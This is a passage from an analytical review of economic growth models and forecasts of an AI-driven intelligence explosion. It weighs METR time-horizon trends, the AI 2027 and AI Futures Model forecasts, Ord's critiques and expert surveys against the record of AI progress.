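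Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines improve just 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6. They also chose the rate at which people improve, 0.5 per cent a year, by "introspection". Their forecasts are best read as examples of what the mechanism can do rather than as reliable predictions.

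In the forward-looking model, a fixed share of output pays for research, new ideas improve the machines, and better machines raise output. Ideas get harder to find at the steep rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy. The two main versions differ in how fast machines improve.

| | AI continues past trends | AI makes all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly lead of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
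| Growth at the start of the simulation | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Strength of the whole feedback loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long-run result | approaches 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

The last two rows apply when automation approaches but never reaches 100 per cent of tasks. The strength of the loop has a threshold of 1, like the growth exponent p, but it measures feedback through the whole economy, including investment in machines.

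The version with continuing trends is a case of bounded acceleration, because growth rises for a very long time and then levels off. By 2060, people are only 13 per cent richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. Even the eventual growth rate of 19 per cent depends on population growing by 1 per cent a year forever. If population stopped growing, the model's long-run growth rate would be zero.

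A loop strength of 0.95 is also very close to the threshold of 1, and would cross it if machines responded about 6 per cent more strongly to new ideas. Crossing it would hardly affect the next few decades, because growth accelerates very slowly on either side of the threshold. A separate run used past trends but let machines take over every task on a definite date. Growth eventually became explosive in that run, but for about 75 years its path was indistinguishable from those of the other runs.

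The faster version supports singular growth. It assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, and that every essential task can eventually be done without people. A single equation with a loop strength of 2.06 and an initial growth rate of 4.2 per cent would reach infinity in about 23 years. The full model takes almost 40 years, a delay that Jones and Tonetti attribute to weak links. If 3 per cent of tasks always required people, the model would never reach infinity, and growth would eventually fall to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve.

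Estimates for the next decade based on today's AI are lower still. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data and arrived at 0.7 points. Either gain would be a small one-off speed-up, and neither estimate accounts for AI that keeps learning to do new kinds of work.

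### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015, published in 2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth. In his model, a singularity depends on whether computers and information can easily replace other inputs. If they can, capital should earn a rising share of income, information technology should make up a growing share of capital, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that on that trend any singularity would be many decades away.

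Data in Jones and Tonetti show that capital's share of income in US private business rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. This change is larger than in the previous 50 years and is in the direction expected if a singularity were approaching. But growth in US income per person has not accelerated to match.

But their model also suggests that capital's share is a poor warning sign. In the version that reaches infinite income before 2060, the share can stay close to 37 per cent throughout. Automation raises the share by giving machines more tasks, but cheaper machines lower the share from tasks they already do, and these effects can cancel out. Nordhaus's result is good evidence that no economic explosion was under way when he wrote, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if automation sped up.

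### Feedback between research and investment

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues make the strongest case on the other side in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They divide research into sectors whose discoveries help one another. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. An economic loop adds to this, because higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes super-exponential, which is how they define explosive growth, if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

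Studying sectors separately can mislead, because two sectors may accelerate towards a singularity together when neither could alone. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.7 per cent and chip progress by 0.4 per cent, and that a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.7 per cent and software progress by 0.4 per cent. If only one of them improves, its growth exponent is 0.7, and its growth rate falls. If both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by about 1.1 per cent. The exponent is then 1.1, and growth in both accelerates towards a singularity.

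Researchers can put such elasticities for any number of sectors into a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each sector. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, explain that acceleration is self-sustaining when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the combined growth exponent when all the sectors move together, and it is 1.1 in the example.

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Growth could therefore become singular before robots do nearly everything, provided the links between sectors are as strong as the calibration assumes. The calibration uses recent trends in AI progress, so it is subject to the same uncertainty about returns to research. As Ord showed, a minimum generation time would also rule out infinite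 growth, though it would still allow several years of extremely fast growth.

The economic loop can be strong even if AI research falls short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues note that, even without better algorithms, higher output can pay for more computing power, which improves AI and raises output again. Their condition for acceleration adds such loops to the purely technological one, whose strength they estimated at 0.56.

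Their formula also gives a rough idea of how much the economy would have to contribute. Suppose returns to research are 1, computing power has a weight of two thirds in research, capability is proportional to effective computing power (computing power times algorithmic efficiency), and data is never scarce. The loops together then reach the threshold when a 1 per cent gain in capability raises output by about 0.26 per cent, which means a tenfold gain in capability would have to raise output by 84 per cent.

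Effective computing power has risen more than tenfold a year, based on the growth rates cited earlier for training computation and algorithms, without noticeably changing the growth rate of the US economy. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same loop can operate inside a single AI company, whose revenue pays for more chips and data. They consider this effect already obvious. It can speed up AI progress while the company remains a small part of the economy, but it can't continue forever unless the company's customers also become much richer or spend a growing share of their income on AI.

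### How quickly people would have to leave their tasks

Weak links don't overturn the result of Davidson and colleagues if machines take over tasks fast enough. The model by Jones and Tonetti gives an idea of what "fast enough" could mean. When capital's share of income is stable, growth in output per person in their model is roughly

people's own improvement + x/(1 − σ)

where x is the yearly percentage fall in the share of tasks that people do. Automation helps because the same number of people can then concentrate on fewer weak links. With a σ of 0.3 and people improving by 0.5 per cent a year, growth depends on x as follows.

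| Yearly fall in people's share of tasks | Time for that share to halve | Yearly growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 years | 2.9% |
| 4% | 17 years | 6.2% |
| 10% | 7 years | 15% |
| 21% | 3.3 years | 30% |

The first row uses the average pace of automation in US private business since 1950, and the second uses the initial pace in the computer-based forecast. The simulations start with slower growth than the table shows, partly because they include a small decline in other productivity. For growth to reach Davidson's threshold of 30 per cent a year, people's share of tasks would have to shrink about 12 times as fast as it has since 1950, and keep shrinking at that rate.

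Better AI could lead to explosive economic growth. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work in AI research, and recent doublings have taken only months. If the whole economy were automated at even a tenth of that speed, growth would be explosive. But METR's measure is based on programming tests, which have little in common with caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building. Firms would also have to build and install machines fast enough for the capital stock to keep pace with output.

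Much of the dispute is therefore about the speed of automation outside software, on which there is very little evidence. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones and Tonetti. The timing is hard to predict from past automation, which did not involve machines that could do almost any job, or from progress on computer tasks, which may not carry over to physical work.

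### Narrow and broad capabilities

All these economic models treat better AI as a general gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. They note that Jones's essay and *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's 2023 review of growth models, largely set this distinction aside. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so that research can accelerate even if AI doesn't become more useful elsewhere.

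Output will also accelerate only if better algorithms keep raising broad capabilities. Suppose algorithmic efficiency, A, has a growth exponent of 1.2 and heads for a singularity. Suppose also that broad capability starts at 1 and equals 10A/(A + 9), so it can never exceed 10, perhaps because AI lacks data on most kinds of work.

| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Broad capability | Gain in broad capability from 1% more efficiency |
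|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 91 | 9.1 | 0.09% |
| 991 | 9.9 | 0.009% |

Broad capability grows at an accelerating percentage rate only until A reaches 2.25. After that, its percentage growth slows, because each gain in algorithms adds too little for even singular growth in A to compensate. If output rises in proportion to broad capability, the economy becomes ten times as productive and then stops gaining from AI, so the acceleration in output is bounded even though AI research continues to accelerate.

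Cunningham and colleagues find such a split plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. A narrow acceleration would probably also cover mathematics and much of programming, where AI can check its answers, so it would have some economic effects. Progress on these tasks might eventually spread to work that is harder to check. Whether it does is an empirical question, and answering it takes more than a single score like the ECI.

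Even broadly capable AI may not raise output smoothly. Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that a technology usually has little effect on a business until it is good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity then rises quickly for a while and levels off once adoption is complete. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines that found this pattern. Steady AI progress could therefore cause a burst of growth if many industries reached that point at about the same time. If few did, even a burst of progress in AI research could leave GDP almost unchanged.

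## What forecasters predict and how their curves have fared

Several groups have predicted dates for the feedback loop. The best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows soon after. One of the growth curves behind it reaches infinity at a finite date, so later data can be used to partly test a very strong version of the claim.

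Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted a scenario that tried to play events all the way through, because no good one existed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that lead forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

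### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The forecast behind *AI 2027* extrapolates METR's time horizon. Besides an ordinary exponential, it includes a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The team's main reason for the second curve was that an AI may need few new skills to move from long tasks to even longer ones. It probably has less to learn in going from one-year to two-year projects than in going from one-day to two-day projects.

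Suppose the horizon's first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second then takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. The doubling times sum to 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, so the horizon reaches infinity at 40 months. This is hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent p of about 1.15.

The date of the singularity is very sensitive to how long the first doubling takes and how much shorter each later one is. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months. With a first doubling of seven months, it takes 70 months. With a first doubling of four months but a reduction of only 5 per cent each time, it takes 80. The date doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start, so a model with a one-minute horizon and a model with a one-hour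 horizon reach infinity on the same day if their doubling times are the same.

The blogger titotal made this objection in a 2025 critique of the forecast, and added that the historical data gave the curve little support. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but kept super-exponential growth as a possibility. The objection is a little weaker for finite milestones. On the super-exponential curve, a model with a one-hour horizon takes about 22 months to reach tasks that take a working month (167 hours), and a model with a one-minute horizon takes about 30. With constant four-month doublings, the same two models take 30 and 53 months. A 60-fold difference in starting horizon therefore delays the milestone by only eight or nine months on the super-exponential curve.

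### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a replacement called the *AI Futures Model*, a single simulation that runs from today's systems to superintelligence. One early milestone is the Automated Coder, which the group defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In an August 2026 update, the group explains that the model uses time horizons to set how much effective computing power this milestone requires.

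Growth can become super-exponential in this model in two ways. First, each doubling of the time horizon may need a smaller increase in effective computing power than the last, which is a restated version of the old assumption. Second, AI speeds up software research, so effective computing power itself grows faster. Only the second is a feedback loop, because the first could occur even if human researchers did all the work.

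The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old one's. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 reports central dates of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. He had thought the original scenario close to fortune-telling, and he attributes the delay to physical limits such as shortages of electricity and chips. The group itself said the delay was in significant part because it now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation. It was therefore assuming a weaker feedback loop, which is a more important concession than a delay in building data centres would have been.

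### The curves against the record

METR introduced the time horizon in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The table projects three curves from that model.

| Months after April 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
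|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 hours | 10.4 hours | 12.2 hours |
| 12 | 6 hours | 15 hours | 19 hours |
| 24 | 20 hours | 117 hours | 760 hours |
| 36 | 65 hours | 940 hours | 7 million hours |
| 40 | 96 hours | 1,900 hours | infinite |

By February 2026, ten months after o3, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Clark's *Automating AI Research*. Two months later, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. The seven-month trend was clearly too slow. The shrinking curve comes closest to both results, but this is very weak evidence for it, because the four-month figure was chosen with hindsight and the measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish 10 hours from 12. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a central estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model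 and an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

The two faster curves separate clearly only in 2027. METR's current tests will not help tell them apart by then. Ord notes that the tasks stop at 16 hours of human time and that METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives doubling times of 196 days for the whole record since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures are weaker evidence of steady acceleration than they seem, because the periods overlap. At 131 days each, about eight doublings fit between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, but at 89 days each, about eight also fit between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, which leaves almost none for 2023. The 89-day figure is therefore so short partly because it follows a year of little growth, when GPT-4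 had few rivals. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. By mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (using horizons at 80 per cent success) and Anthropic both put the doubling time at about four months.

How much acceleration appears in Clark's own list of horizons depends heavily on the dates used. The horizons are 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. If they are spaced a year apart, the horizon doubled 3.0, 3.3 and 3.2 times in successive years, which is hardly any acceleration. With the models' release dates (March 2023 for GPT-4, December 2024 for the full version of o1 and December 2025 for GPT-5.2), the average doubling time fell from 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1 to 3.8 months between o1 and GPT-5.2.

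Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before it, at about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 update gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, which is about 16 points a year. If 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in training computation, as estimated earlier, this steady rise corresponds to effective computing power growing roughly tenfold every year. So the ECI's growth sped up once, and since then the effective computing power implied by the scores of released models has grown close to exponentially.

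*AI 2027* also graded its own predictions early in 2026. It found that the quantities it had forecast for 2025 had moved at about two thirds of the scenario's pace, though most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that point the record fit fast exponential growth better than the curve the scenario had used.

### A single shift or continuing acceleration

A single switch from one exponential to a faster one can look like continuing acceleration for years. Suppose the doubling time drops overnight from seven months to four and then stays there. An analyst who always calculates the average doubling time over the previous three years will get 5.6 months one year after the change, 4.7 after two years, and 4.0 only after three.

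METR's findings at Anthropic are similarly ambiguous. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. That would make progress about twice as fast, which is equally consistent with a lasting shift to a faster exponential and with a growth rate that is still rising.

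thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule out the interpretation that Mythos brought only a single jump. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October 2026, and that METR thought AI was contributing a growing share of the acceleration. Three models in about four months can show that fast progress continued after Mythos, but they are too few to show whether the growth rate was still rising.

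It is also unclear how the doubling at Anthropic fits with the steady ECI. If the best public scores had risen at twice the earlier rate from October 2025, they would have gained about 26 points by September 2026, far more than the 17 they gained in the slightly longer period since GPT-5. But Epoch's index covers all developers and leaves out unreleased models, while METR compared Anthropic's progress only with the company's own earlier progress. The acceleration may be recent, confined to one company, or partly an effect of Anthropic's version of the index.

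Growth can keep accelerating without leading to a singularity. In Ord's example, a measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This function eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date.

### How a time horizon can become infinite

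Ord objects to the time horizon because it could go to infinity without anything explosive happening. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour of a task without a fatal mistake, its 50 per cent horizon is about 6.6 hours. At 99 per cent the horizon is 69 hours, and at 99.9 per cent it is 693 hours. At 100 per cent the horizon is infinite, but the agent has only gone from very rare mistakes to none.

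Ord explains this with a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, which physicists took decades to trace to the choice of coordinates. An infinite time horizon would likewise be a "coordinate singularity", because another measure of the same system, its success rate, only reaches 100 per cent on that date. Other systems might still solve much harder problems with less computing power.

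The possibility of an infinite horizon partly supports the forecast in *AI 2027*. Skilled people can keep working on a project for as long as it takes, so an AI that matched them might have an unlimited horizon, and doubling times would have to get shorter on the way there. But the same argument makes the curve a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. A horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of research, and Ord doubts that its growth would do much to shorten the generation time, which would have to fall towards zero for singular growth.

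The kind of task matters too. An earlier paper by Ord, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), points out that a computer could score all 170 tasks in METR's original set, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. It also highlights the gap between horizons at different success rates. For Opus 4.5, the horizon drops from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success to 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If the model failed at a constant rate per hour, as in the example above, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 93 minutes. It therefore fails on short tasks more often than its 50 per cent horizon would suggest, which matters for research that nobody checks.

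METR also has trouble measuring how long tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

The same paper estimates how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI, and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models made the easier gain in 2023 and 2024 and the harder one in 2025. If the paper is right, growth in their underlying ability sped up more in 2025 than growth in their horizons did. This strengthens the case that the pace changed at least once, although the estimate of difficulty comes from the same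 limited set of software tasks.

When METR first published the trend, many readers took it as a forecast of human-level AI within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the study showed little about human-level AI beyond evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The study still shows little about human-level AI, for Ord's reasons, but the evidence against aggressive forecasts looks weaker now because horizons later grew much faster than the study's trend.

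### The return to 2027

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had already moved its dates slightly earlier. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, it moved them much further in the same direction. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes the new forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much:

- All the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, at some point in 2027. Lifland's median had been around 2030.
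- They put the chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

They calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had given the kind of acceleration that took place only about a 4 per cent chance.

The forecasters moved their dates by about three years largely because of METR's heavily redacted report on one company, though they also considered other evidence. thezvi, who also expects very fast progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and thinks that some people are overreacting. The group's record is another reason for caution. Its dates moved three to five years later in December 2025 and about three years earlier in November 2026. These shifts are much larger than the one-year differences that the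 forecasts are meant to settle.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had reached a similar view in May from public sources. He thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He argues that most AI research consists of scaling systems up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that AI is already good at this kind of engineering. For example, Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

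Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, and expects slower progress if it never does. His forecast is therefore about automation and doesn't specify the shape of the growth curve. The same is true of a forecast he cites from Cotra, who thought it reasonable to expect time horizons of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. Reaching that from 12 hours in February requires a doubling about every three and a half months, which would continue the recent exponential trend without further acceleration.

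### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues gave the possibility of an explosion its broadest scientific backing so far. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Either bounded acceleration or a large one-off speed-up is enough to meet this definition.

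In their central calculation, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. They also point out that a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years at the current rate of efficiency improvement, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They say that "some tentative extrapolations" have AI completing several-month research projects by the middle of 2028.

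The paper is more cautious than its author list might suggest. It describes recent AI progress as "rapid but largely steady" and the evidence for an explosion as mixed and in some cases indirect. It says that long training runs are the most important process that takes a fixed amount of time, and that there is no direct evidence of how much such processes would slow the loop. Like the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, it places productivity gains from AI still below the threshold for an explosion, but it says newer systems are probably getting close.

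The agreement of so many scientists is good evidence that the idea deserves serious attention. It adds less evidence that an explosion will happen, because the paper reviews existing work and two of its authors, Davidson and Eth, created much of the framework it relies on.

### Surveys and panels

Larger groups of forecasters have answered questions that bear on the milder versions of the claim.

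| Who answered | What they were asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | Will a feedback loop make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years? | 53% thought this at least 50% likely |
| AI experts, 2025 | Will AI progress become three times as fast by 2029? | Median 20% |
| Superforecasters, 2025 | The same question | Median 8% |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists? | Median 80% |
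| The same panel, if the answer is yes | In what year? | Median 2050 |

The first result comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes it as the largest sample of machine-learning researchers up to that time. The survey question assumed that AI had automated most research and development but set no date for that, so respondents could think the feedback loop likely and still expect it only in the distant future. The question also concerned faster technological progress in general, which is a stronger claim than faster progress in AI alone.

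The second and third results come from a pilot study by METR. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, usually without special knowledge of AI. A threefold acceleration could be a one-off speed-up, so even the experts' 20 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a self-sustaining explosion. The 20 per cent figure now looks low. METR's central figure for the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026 was already about twofold, with threefold at the top of its range, and more than three years remained before the end of 2029. However, the rest of the industry may be moving more slowly.

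The last two results are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It counts an AI as generally intelligent only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters gave a median year of 2047. The two dates are about 20 years later than the AI Futures Project's. The stricter definition explains part of the gap, but a panel that expected an intelligence explosion in the next few years would not give a median of 2050, even under this definition.

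None of these questions was about growth without limit, let alone infinite growth, so the answers don't show how many experts accept the strongest versions of the claim.

### What forecasting errors reveal

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Forecasters can fall further and further behind even a steady exponential, so this does not by itself show that progress is accelerating. Suppose they expect time horizons to double every seven months, but the true doubling time is a constant four months. The horizon will be about 2.4 times as long as they expected after one year, and about six times as long after two.

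Errors about the growth rate itself are more informative. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Like Kokotajlo's 4 per cent, these forecasts of acceleration came from people who take the feedback loop seriously. METR's central estimate is well above them, which is evidence that the loop had become stronger than well-informed observers thought. But METR's range starts at 1.3, and if AI caused only about 80 per cent of the speed-up, the bottom of that range is consistent with Greenblatt's forecast.
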